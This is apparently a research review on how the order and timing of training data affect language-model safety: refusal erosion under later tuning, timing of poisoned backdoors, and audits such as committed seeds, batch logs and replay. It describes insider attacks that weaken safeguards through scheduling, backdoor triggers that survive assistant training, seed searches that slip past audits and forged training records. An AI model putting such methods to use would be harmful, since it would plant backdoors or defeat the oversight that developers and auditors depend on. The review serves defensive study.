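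They compared it with their own method, MORA, which rewrites prompts so that one message contains both an ordinary request and a harmful one. The model then learns to help with the first and refuse the second in a single answer. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the same swap in *OrthAlign*, whose method leaves the prompts unchanged and restricts the later task's updates to directions in weight space that have little effect on what the model learned from the earlier task.

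In the table, the harmless rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answered safely. The helpful win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a comparison model's.

| Method | Order of training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | – | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Plain DPO | Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Plain DPO | Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
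| Plain DPO | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Plain DPO | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| OrthAlign | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| OrthAlign | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% |
| MORA | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 99.3% | 73.2% |
| MORA | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 99.8% | 64.4% |

With every method, the model did better on whichever task came last. Under plain DPO, harmlessness training alone brought the harmless rate to 90.4%, but later helpfulness training lowered it to 56.5%. Late data is wasted less here than in pretraining, because each task has its own learning-rate schedule and training on the later task starts again with large steps.

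Both papers describe their methods as robust to training order, based on the average of the two scores, but the separate scores are more mixed. Swapping the order of the tasks changed the harmless rate by 18.5 points with plain DPO, 4.6 with OrthAlign and 0.5 with MORA. It changed the helpful win rate by 9.9, 9.3 and 8.9 points respectively, so neither method made the helpful win rate much less sensitive to order. MORA's harmless rates are also so close to 100% that they had little room to differ.

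The size of the plain DPO effect is uncertain. Lin and colleagues report a harmless rate of 56.5% in one part of their paper and 66.5% in another, for what appears to be the same harmlessness-first run. The higher figure would reduce the gap from 18.5 points to 8.5. The two papers also share an author and several baselines, so neither independently confirms the other, and neither gives error ranges for the swap.

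Later training can weaken a model's safety even when the training examples have nothing to do with harmful requests. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 3,000 randomly chosen examples of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. When they instead chose 3,000 examples with moderate-sized gradients, it rose only to 5.8%. They report that the benefit holds across different task orders, but the method protects the model by leaving examples out of its training data.

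An insider could use these effects to make a model less safe by scheduling harmlessness training before helpfulness training. The dataset would look the same, and the model would seem more helpful. But the model would handle harmful requests worse in general, and a standard safety test would expose this. Choosing the order of two tasks lets a developer trade one broad skill against another, but planting a specific hidden response would take much finer control.

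## Does it matter what a language model sees last?

Swapping the order of harmlessness and helpfulness training changes scores that developers routinely check. Late data can also have an effect that those scores don't measure, because two models can behave alike and then react differently to the same further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) looked for this effect in *Similar Models Learn Differently* by varying the final window, the last stretch of pretraining data.

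### Six models with different final windows

They started from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. From it they trained six branches, each on another 500 million tokens from a single source:

- **Web:** general web pages.
- **Filtered web:** web pages chosen with a different quality filter.
- **Normative discourse:** written rules for AI behaviour, discussions of alignment, and records of people's preferences and values.
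- **Safety text:** harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.
- **Mathematics:** web pages about mathematics.
- **Synthetic education:** machine-written teaching material.

Every branch then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. After that came the same preference tuning, by DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers. The pairs rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety, so the model lost some of its refusals as a side effect. Lu and colleagues call this loss refusal erosion:

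refusal erosion = share of harmful requests refused before preference tuning − share refused after it

Comparing only final refusal rates would mix up how often a branch refused at the start with how much of that refusal it lost. A program counted refusals by searching the first 300 characters of each answer for ten phrases such as "I cannot". A trained classifier gave the same result as the program on 97% to 99% of answers.

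The table shows the erosion, in percentage points, on three standard sets of harmful requests. The researchers left out test requests that also appeared in the safety text.

| Test set | Web branch | Safety branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web branch refused 89.5% of the requests before preference tuning and about 57% afterwards. The safety branch's refusal rate fell less, from 88.2% to about 64%.

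Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Lu and colleagues trained both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and only 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

### How closely the branches matched

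After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety branches scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The match on general ability is weak evidence, because these small and barely trained models scored about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would give on a test with four possible answers per question. More capable models might have shown a difference.

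The branches were similar in refusal but probably not identical. With only three runs per branch, none differed significantly from the safety branch, but three of the five comparisons came close to the usual threshold. A joint test of all six branches gave an F value of 3.3, and for 18 runs anything above about 3.1 would normally count as evidence of a difference. These differences don't undermine the main result, since the safety branch started lower and an initial gap of one point can't account for an 8-point difference in erosion.

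The three runs used different seeds for fine-tuning, preference tuning and testing, but they shared a single pretraining run for each window, so an accident in that run would have affected all three. Two further experiments make it unlikely that such an accident explains the result. The original safety branch had repeated a corpus of 219 million tokens to fill its window, so Lu and colleagues trained another branch on a single pass through the corpus, and it kept most of the protection. They also repeated the comparison with Pythia-1B, where average erosion was 25.3 points for the web branch and 10.5 for the safety branch. But the Pythia branches were less well matched, with refusal rates of 84.3% and 79.6% before preference tuning.

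It is less clear what in the safety text protects refusal. The normative text contained more explicit refusals but gave no consistent protection, so the model was probably not just picking up stock phrases. Filtered web text and mathematics did not help either. But the synthetic education branch, whose window had nothing to do with safety, ended with an overall refusal rate not significantly different from the safety branch's. Preference tuning moved the weights of the web and safety branches by almost exactly the same amount, which rules out the simple explanation that the safety branch had become harder to change. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism.

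### The same text in two orders

The six branches were trained on different text, so on their own they show the effect of content. To test order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches from the same checkpoint. Both received the same 500 million tokens of filtered web text and 500 million of safety text, but in opposite orders, so only the staging differed. The table gives the erosion under the same preference tuning.

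| Test set | Safety text last | Safety text first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 | 19.0 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 34.8 | 50.7 | 15.9 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 | 15.0 |

Changing the order made nearly twice as much difference as replacing web text with safety text had in the main experiment. With the safety text first, the branch lost about as much refusal as the web branch on AdvBench and XSTest, and considerably more on BeaverTails. Another 500 million tokens of web text apparently removed the benefit of the safety text.

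Of all the results so far, this comes closest to showing that order alone can change a language model's safety. However, Lu and colleagues do not report how often these two branches refused harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, and their significance tests cover only the six main branches. If the two already differed at that point, an ordinary refusal test would have revealed the difference. The six main branches matched, which makes it plausible that these two did as well but doesn't establish it. So only the experiment that changed the data has demonstrated a hidden difference.

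The experiment also lacked a branch that mixed the two kinds of text evenly. An ordinary shuffle might have given nearly as much protection as putting the safety text last, in which case the notable effect would be the harm from putting it first. It might also have given almost none. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell which of the two orders is unusual.

### Limits of the protection

The effect depends on the size of the final window relative to the training before it. Lu and colleagues kept the window at 500 million tokens and started it from later checkpoints. Protection here is the web branch's erosion minus the safety branch's, averaged over the three test sets. The first figure is higher than the earlier 8.2 because this comparison includes the overlapping requests.

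| Tokens before the window | Window as a share of earlier training | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The middle figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across runs. Shrinking the window while starting from the 49-billion-token checkpoint gave similar results. A window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, and one of 5 million had almost none.

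This would make it hard for someone to change a large model by slipping in a small block of text at the end of training. It would be less of an obstacle for the people who plan the data schedule. SmolLM3's last stage, for example, had 1.1 trillion tokens, or 11% of the roughly 10 trillion before it. But Lu and colleagues did not test a window of 1% or more on a model already trained on trillions of tokens, and such a model might respond differently.

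The safety branch also refused more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, and scored 0.9 points lower on average across four tests of general ability. A classifier that judged whether the answers were harmful found at most a weak difference between the two branches. So the safety branch mostly kept a general tendency to refuse, and did not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On Pythia, the safety branch did not refuse more harmless requests.

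### A hidden susceptibility

The branches differ in how susceptible they are to later training, which tests of their current behaviour don't measure. After that training, an ordinary refusal test reveals the difference. This is not a backdoor, because no trigger switches the behaviour on and nobody chose a particular response for the model to give.

A developer who runs the whole process and tests the final model would therefore notice the low refusal rate, but not its cause. The risk is greater when a model changes hands partway through training. For example, a company might release a model after supervised fine-tuning, and its customers might then train it further on their own data. An insider at the company could have scheduled the safety text early, so that the model passes the company's tests but loses more of its refusals when customers train it. The customers' data wouldn't need to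 contain anything harmful, since training on finding common divisors lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 17 points.

Such an insider could make the model's safeguards more fragile but could not choose its outputs. The insider would also need the customer to train the model further, and the result would look like the ordinary weakening of safety that often follows fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report both a model's scores and what it was trained on last.

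### When poisoned examples arrive

Backdoors planted through poisoned data also depend on timing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that 250 poisoned documents, scattered at random through pretraining, can plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In an appendix, they also tested whether the poison's position in fine-tuning matters.

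They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed. The training data contained three kinds of example:

- harmful requests with the trigger, paired with compliant answers (the poison);
- an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals;
- harmless instructions, which made up the rest.

Each run lasted one epoch and used 1,000 or 10,000 examples in total, with batches of 32 and a constant learning rate of 0.00005. The researchers either scattered the harmful examples of both kinds among the harmless ones or put them all in a block at the start or the end. They ran each setting five times and reported the median.

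Scattering the poisoned examples through the training data worked best. A block at the end worked about as well if it contained at least 100 poisoned examples. A block of 20 was enough at the start but failed at the end. This is surprising, because the thousands of harmless examples that follow an early block should weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate did fall almost to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

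The appendix text and a chart caption are not entirely consistent about early poison. According to the text, 20 examples at the start were sufficient, but the caption describes early poison as "mostly ineffective". In both, scattered poison is the most reliable and enough poison at the end works well.

The researchers tentatively suggest that training on harmless examples shifts the weights in a way that makes a backdoor harder to learn but doesn't fully remove one that is already there. As support, they note that an attack at the end of training needed fewer poisoned examples after about 1,000 harmless ones than after about 10,000. They say they can't explain well why this happens, and describe it as a sign that poisoning depends on the path of training.

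The optimizer might also contribute. Twenty poisoned examples and their 20 clean counterparts fill little more than one batch of 32, so a block at either end affects only about two updates. If the runs used AdamW, the first updates would have been unusually large, because the optimizer has no past gradients to average at the start and divides the first gradient by its own size. The same examples at the end would have moved the weights less. Resetting the optimizer's state just before the late block would test this.

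The number of updates that include poison could also explain why scattering works so well. A run of 10,000 examples has about 313 updates, and 20 scattered examples would reach almost 20 of them. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and varied how densely they packed poison into each batch. With more poison in each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Regrouping the same examples into fewer batches could therefore weaken an attack.

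The learning rate matters too, as it did for curricula. When Souly and colleagues lowered the rate steadily until the end of fine-tuning, the block at the end became much less effective.

In all these experiments, the backdoor comes from the poisoned examples, but the order of the training data can determine whether the model learns it, even when the numbers of each kind of example stay the same. Someone who controls only the order could therefore make a few poisoned examples already in the dataset more effective. Shuffling, which LeDoux recommends as a precaution against a teacher that chooses the order, would give no protection here, because poisoned examples are most effective when they are scattered through the data.

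### How long a backdoor lasts

Souly and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor is harder to plant late in pretraining, when the model has seen more clean text. They took Pythia checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 updates and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples, at the same low learning rate. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches. The amount of earlier clean training made little difference, in contrast to the fine-tuning result.

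Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data, until each version worked almost every time. They then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 updates, and the success rates fell at different speeds. One dropped faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 updates. As with the OLMo branches, similar scores before further training did not predict how much would remain after it. They caution that three cases are too few to say which kind of mixture makes a backdoor last longest.

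Early poisoning can also help an attacker avoid detection, because later clean training can make the backdoor more precise. Immediately after the attack, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. These false activations disappeared quickly during clean training, while the backdoor itself lost reliability slowly.

It was unclear whether such a backdoor would also survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues removed the Pythia backdoor almost completely with a simplified version of that training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor survived in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, after poison made up 0.1% of their pretraining data. After the larger model went through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning,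 the attack still succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% to 12.5% of prompts, depending on where the trigger appeared. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on standard benchmarks.

### When models forget

The clearest evidence that the effect of early data fades comes from a study of memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and inserted texts such as book passages, invented biographies and test-set questions. Some texts appeared once and others up to 256 times. Together, the insertions made up only 0.08% of the training data.

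In six of the models, the inserted texts appeared during only one half or one quarter of training. When they appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, though earlier checkpoints show that it had learned some and then forgotten them. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive material early in training.

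*Hubble* points out that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. A text that the model can't recite may still have left traces. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on repeated news articles, for example, a model began to recover forgotten articles before it saw them again. The *Hubble* results show that early texts become harder to extract, but not that the weights return to what they would have been without those texts.

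### When early exposure helps

Early exposure can make a skill more durable even when it has no visible effect at first. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models first on general web text, then on a target subject such as music, and finally on an unrelated subject such as chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part of the music data into the web text.

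After the music stage, models with and without this early exposure predicted music about equally well. After the chemistry stage, the models with early exposure had lost less of this ability. Those models had also trained on more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model trained on each piece of music data exactly once, and only the split between the first two stages varied. Moving more of the music into the first stage made the models worse at music right after the second stage but better after the third. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the extremes.

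Here too, the training data was the same and only its staging differed. The arrangement with the better immediate scores lasted less well. Most of these experiments used models with 135 million parameters. The benefit of early exposure also appeared in most of the tests on models with a billion parameters, but in one, where the second stage taught the model to follow instructions, early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between remembering that skill and learning the new subject.

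To explain the result, Feng and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer linear network. Some of its features are shared between subjects, and others are useful only for the target subject. If pretraining never uses a specialised feature, the feature's weights in both layers stay near zero. Later training barely changes them, because the gradient in each layer is multiplied by the weight in the other. The network then learns the target subject by changing the shared features, and training on the next subject reverses those changes. Mixing some target data into pretraining establishes the specialised features, which training on the next subject leaves unchanged.

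They also looked for the pattern in OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose training they could not change. They fine-tuned its instruction-following version on chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 of its earlier fine-tuning examples. It forgot roughly a quarter as much on examples that were familiar to the pretrained model as on unfamiliar ones that the instruction-following version predicted equally well. This is a correlation, but it extends the finding to a larger model.

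Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, found similar benefits in models with a billion parameters. They mixed 300 million tokens of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs into 200 billion tokens of pretraining, repeating them as needed, and then fine-tuned on the same material. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this lowered the loss on new examples by 0.8% to 2.0%, and the models forgot less general knowledge. Adding general text during fine-tuning helped the models that had seen the material only at that stage, but did not close the gap.

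Small datasets were an exception. With only 30 million tokens of music, introducing them in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than repeating them from the start. Baek and colleagues attribute this to overfitting from too much repetition. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on each music token the same number of times, between six and seven, at their lowest early mixing rate (0.1% of 200 billion tokens) as in the late version (1% of 20 billion). The timing itself seems to have made a difference.

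In one study, the best time to start adding safety data depended on how the model generated text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They started adding rewritten harmful text and examples of refusal at the beginning, after 20% of training or after 60%. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% usually gave the safest models. Starting from the beginning was best when generation included a search that discards continuations the model associates with harmful content.

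Starting safety data earlier also meant using more of it in total, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that quantity alone can't explain the results, since more safety data did not consistently produce safer models. All three schedules included safety data until the end of pretraining, so the experiment compares starting points and does not test what happens when safety data come early and then stop.

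### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different meanings of "early". Baek and colleagues spread the early material through all of pretraining. Both they and Feng and colleagues then trained the model on the same subject in a separate stage. In *Hubble*, and in the OLMo branch trained on safety text first, the material appeared for a while and then stopped. The effects of early exposure seem to fade unless later training returns to the subject.

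The results also depend on when researchers measure them. Late data usually have a stronger effect immediately after training, if the learning rate is still high enough and the model gets enough updates. Earlier exposure matters more once the model has learned something else. The final window in the OLMo experiment was late in pretraining but came before supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. In that sense, its result agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that a model retained a fine-tuned behaviour better if it had already seen related material.

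The simplified network doesn't explain why the OLMo branch trained on safety text first didn't keep its protection during the web text that followed. In that network, training on unrelated text leaves specialised features untouched. Real features probably overlap more than the theory assumes, and weight decay, which the theory leaves out, can shrink features that later data don't use.

An attacker who places a block of data at the end of training can have a strong effect, but few later updates remain to make a backdoor more precise, and a decaying learning rate may leave the block with little effect. The effect of an early block is likely to fade. Spreading the data throughout training avoids both problems, but the attack then depends on the data's content and hardly at all on its order.

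## Could an auditor detect a manipulated order?

An auditor can search the training data for poisoned examples, but tampering with the order doesn't add any. Even when a dataset contains poison, an auditor who judges its examples one at a time can reach the wrong conclusion.

### Examples that are harmful only in company

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With this mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the 5,000 lists alone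 for the same number of updates had no such effect.

The same thing happened in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to each and labelled them all as 7. After training on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network mistook 9.8% of new patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the extra data raised the error rate only when it contrasted with the poisoned images.

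Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Every one of them contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), and the model finds it easier to link German with the task. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists of numbers, so the German never appears. The clean lists contain the task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as:

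strength = 1 / (1 + c/poisoned examples + c/(a + q × clean examples))

Here q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1, a represents the model's resistance to linking German with the task, and c represents its resistance to linking German with the name. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the strength is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

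An auditor who tested only the suspicious part of this dataset, by reading it or even by training a model on it, would conclude that it was harmless. These experiments changed the dataset's contents, so they are not evidence about order. But adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. This hints that how examples are grouped into batches could matter too, although the amount of clean data also changed. The language-model results come from fine-tuning two small models on poison that the researchers built for the purpose.

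### Do the batches look random?

To detect a change in order, an auditor needs information about the training run as well as the data. The table compares four checks. The last column covers an attacker who tries many seeds and keeps an ordinary shuffle that happens to suit them.

| Check | Strict reordering | Regrouping | Resampling | Staging | Shuffle chosen by seed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
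| Statistical tests on the batches | If it leaves a trend | If the batches look unusual | If some examples recur too often | Yes, if pronounced | No |
| Seed from an outside party | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it | Only within a stage | Prevents it |
| Accurate log of the batches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact replay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A "yes" for the log or the replay means that the auditor can detect a departure from the order the developer declared. The outside seed works only if the training program uses it.

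Statistical tests are the easiest of these to run, since they need only a list of the examples in each batch. They detect crude regrouping easily. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, the chance that a random batch of 32 comes entirely from one class is about 1 in 10³¹. LeDoux argues that gradient statistics within each batch look normal under a structured order, but the contents of the batches can still reveal it. His stride order put only eight or nine different first numbers into a batch of 256 sums, where a random batch would have about 253. His fixed random order would pass that test, but comparing two epochs would show that the order never changed.

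Strict reordering doesn't change what is in each batch, so the auditor has to look for a trend across the epoch, for example in the average loss, the length of the texts or their source. If the order were random, the correlation between a batch's position and any such property would normally be within about 0.08 of zero in an epoch of 1,563 batches. Sorting the batches by loss would bring it close to 1. But moving five well-chosen batches to the end would barely change it, and an auditor who didn't know the attacker's trigger would have no reason to find those five suspicious.

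The auditor could test the random number generator instead. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) show in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that a doctored generator can easily pass such tests. They attacked randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times to estimate how large a disturbance a classifier can withstand. They made the estimate up to 81 times too large by altering one bit in every 64 of the generator's output.

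Three of NIST's standard tests detected all the doctored generators when given a million bits. But NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits, and the two subtlest generators kept passing until the input exceeded about 100,000 bits. Tests can also raise false alarms. PCG64, a sound generator, failed one test of whether its noise followed a bell curve.

Dahiya and colleagues argue that machine learning needs its own standards and tests for random numbers, because cryptographers mainly want numbers that nobody can predict, while a training program may need numbers that accurately follow a particular distribution. They did not attack shuffling, where a test would have less data. A run of ten epochs produces only ten shuffles, so if a doctored generator tended to put certain examples last, the pattern would be hard to tell from chance. If the attacker has only searched for a seed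 that gives a useful order, the generator is sound and will pass every test.

### Shuffling faults in ordinary code

An unusual order doesn't prove an attack, because ordinary programs sometimes shuffle badly. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) searched public GitHub code for programs that group examples into batches before shuffling the batches. They found 290 files that did this and about 10,800 that shuffled the examples first, so about 2.6% had the steps the wrong way round. The search matched a pattern in the code, so some of the 290 may be harmless, for instance because the examples were already in random order on disk.

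With the steps reversed, the same examples share a batch in every epoch, and the order of the stored file determines which ones. If the file is sorted by class, nearly every batch will contain a single class, and batches like that did lasting damage in the 2021 experiments. The fault also gives more power to an attacker who can rearrange the stored file but can't change the training code, because the program will keep together whatever groups the attacker chooses.

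Another common fault is to shuffle only within a small buffer. The program shuffles and batches, say, the first 1,000 examples, then moves on to the next 1,000. An example near the end of the file can never appear early in an epoch, so the file's order divides training into stages.

Annamalai and colleagues studied these faults because they weaken privacy. They tested a version of SGD that adds noise to the gradients to hide whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Epsilon is the upper limit on how much can leak, so lower values mean better privacy. Developers often calculate epsilon as if the program drew each batch independently, even though it shuffles the data instead. In a test with a calculated epsilon of 0.1, the researchers measured a leak of at least 0.09 with a full shuffle, 0.29 with a buffer of 1,000 out of 10,000 examples, and 1.00 with batching before shuffling.

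The researchers used up to a million repeated observations to detect the faults from a program's behaviour. They could detect batching before shuffling only under the strongest assumptions, which let the auditor set the gradient of every example. A log makes detection much easier. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, two that share a batch of 32 in one epoch have a 0.06% chance of sharing one in the next if the program shuffles properly, but will always share one if it batches before shuffling.

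### How many seeds would an attacker have to try?

A harmless-looking line of code that fixes the seed doesn't reveal how many other seeds somebody tried first. Suppose an unwanted behaviour appears in one ordinary shuffle out of 1,000. The chance that at least one of n seeds produces it is:

chance = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Seeds tried | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
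| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

An attacker could make 3,000 attempts on a small classifier that trains in minutes. Training a large language model 3,000 times is infeasible, but the attacker might not need full runs. If the behaviour depended mainly on the last 1% of training, the attacker could start each attempt from the same late checkpoint, and 2,995 attempts would take about as much compute as 30 full runs. Searching with a smaller model would take even less compute, but the seed might not carry over to the larger one, just as GraB's saved order did not carry over to a new run of a neural network.

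The attacker also needs the final run to reproduce the successful trial. Small hardware differences can cause two runs with the same seed to end with different weights. A behaviour that the order tends to produce should still appear, but one that arose by chance in a single run might not.

One defence is to make the developer commit to a seed before training starts by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the seed but nobody can use to recover it. The commitment stops the developer from changing the order in response to the model's progress, which the 2021 backdoor attack did by using the current weights to pick each batch. The developer could still search for a seed that plants the hidden behaviour before publishing the hash.

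Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) go further in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* by calculating the seed from the data. They hash every training example, join the hashes to a number the developer chooses, and hash the result. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order. A developer therefore can't craft examples to have a particular effect at a particular moment, because the developer doesn't know what the weights will be when the model trains on each example.

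The scheme prevents a developer from designing an order, but not from trying many and choosing one. The developer's number is meant to let honest developers run several experiments on the same data. It has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, far more than the 2,995 needed in the example. Removing the number wouldn't fully prevent this kind of search, since the developer could still get a new seed by adding a space to one document.

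An outside party can prevent the search by supplying the seed only after the developer has fixed the data and the code. The attacker then gets one attempt, with a 0.1% chance of success. If the developer doesn't trust the outside party, both can commit to secret numbers, reveal them, and hash them together to produce the seed. Neither can steer the seed alone, as long as neither can back out after seeing the other's number.

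This takes almost no effort, but restarts can undermine it. If each of the 40 manual restarts of K2-Horizon's largest model had used a new random seed, and the behaviour depended only on the remaining data, an attacker would have had 41 attempts and a 4% chance of success. Deriving the seed after each restart by a fixed rule would prevent this.

With an outside seed, the developer can also still choose the order of the stages, because the seed only determines how data is shuffled within each stage, such as web text in one and mathematics in another. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data as it goes and nobody can hash that data in advance.

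### Recording and replaying the run

An outside seed doesn't help if the training program doesn't use it. To check whether it does, the auditor needs a log that records each batch as it enters the update. A log of the data loader's planned batches would miss any later tampering.

Such a log is small. If K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, each of its 1.1 million batches would contain 2,432 sequences. Storing an eight-byte identifier for each sequence would take about 21 gigabytes for the whole run, compared with about 64 gigabytes for one copy of the model's weights at two bytes per weight. The auditor can use the log to recompute the order that the seed should have produced and compare it with the recorded order. This check can fail if whoever manipulated the order also wrote the log.

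An auditor can test whether the log is true by replaying part of the training. The auditor starts from a saved checkpoint, trains on the batches listed in the log, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues built a protocol on this idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), originally to let a model's owner prove they had done the work of training it. The owner saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a list of the examples used between saves, cryptographic signatures of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.

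Replayed weights rarely match the originals exactly because of hardware differences, so the protocol accepts any result within a fixed distance. It also saves computing power by replaying only the largest updates in each epoch. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a forger can exploit both features. If every step in a forged record is tiny, any error falls within the allowed distance. And if the forger knows which steps the auditor will replay, only those need to be genuine. In tests on two image classifiers, forged records passed and took a small fraction of the computing power needed for training.

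Making the tolerance proportional to the size of each step stopped all the attacks known at the time. But Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet prove a scheme of this kind secure. A proof would require a better model of hardware noise. It would also require knowing whether someone who already has the final weights can construct a valid training history with less computation than training takes.

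Their forgers had never trained the model. Someone hiding a manipulated order is in a stronger position, because all the checkpoints are genuine and only the claimed order of the data between them is false. An auditor replaying the training has to detect the difference that order makes to the model, which may be smaller than the tolerance. Fang and colleagues point out that the settings in one earlier experiment allowed a model to differ by 10% after 100 steps. Sorting a whole segment might exceed such a limit, but swapping a few neighbouring batches almost certainly would not.

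Replaying the whole training run would take as much computing power as the original training. Choi and colleagues note that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. If an auditor instead replays ten of 1,000 segments, chosen at random, the chance of including a manipulated one is 1% if only one was manipulated and about 65% if 100 were. Since late batches often have the strongest immediate effect, it would make sense to always replay the end of each stage and choose the other segments at random.

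*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the tolerance. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different sequence can change the last digit. Different types of graphics processor split up the work differently, and the resulting differences grow over many updates. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on three types of processor with the same seed and data order, and the models still came out different.

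They solve this by calculating with more digits than the model needs and rounding the results at regular points, which usually removes the difference. Occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that one machine would round up and the other down, so the trainer records which way its machine rounded and the auditor copies that choice. With this method, the researchers reproduced every weight exactly across the three processor types for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a fine-tuned language model with 117 million.

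Exact replay also makes disputes easier to settle. The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes in pairs, layer by layer, into a tree with a single hash at the top that represents the whole run. If their top hashes differ, the trainer and auditor compare hashes down the tree to find the first checkpoint where their runs diverged. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten more comparisons. A third party can then decide who is right by rerunning only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

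The auditor still has to repeat the whole run to produce those hashes. The trainer could instead supply a cryptographic proof that the training was correct, but that is much slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one batch of 16 images. Trusted hardware is faster, but a client loses all protection if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one processor.

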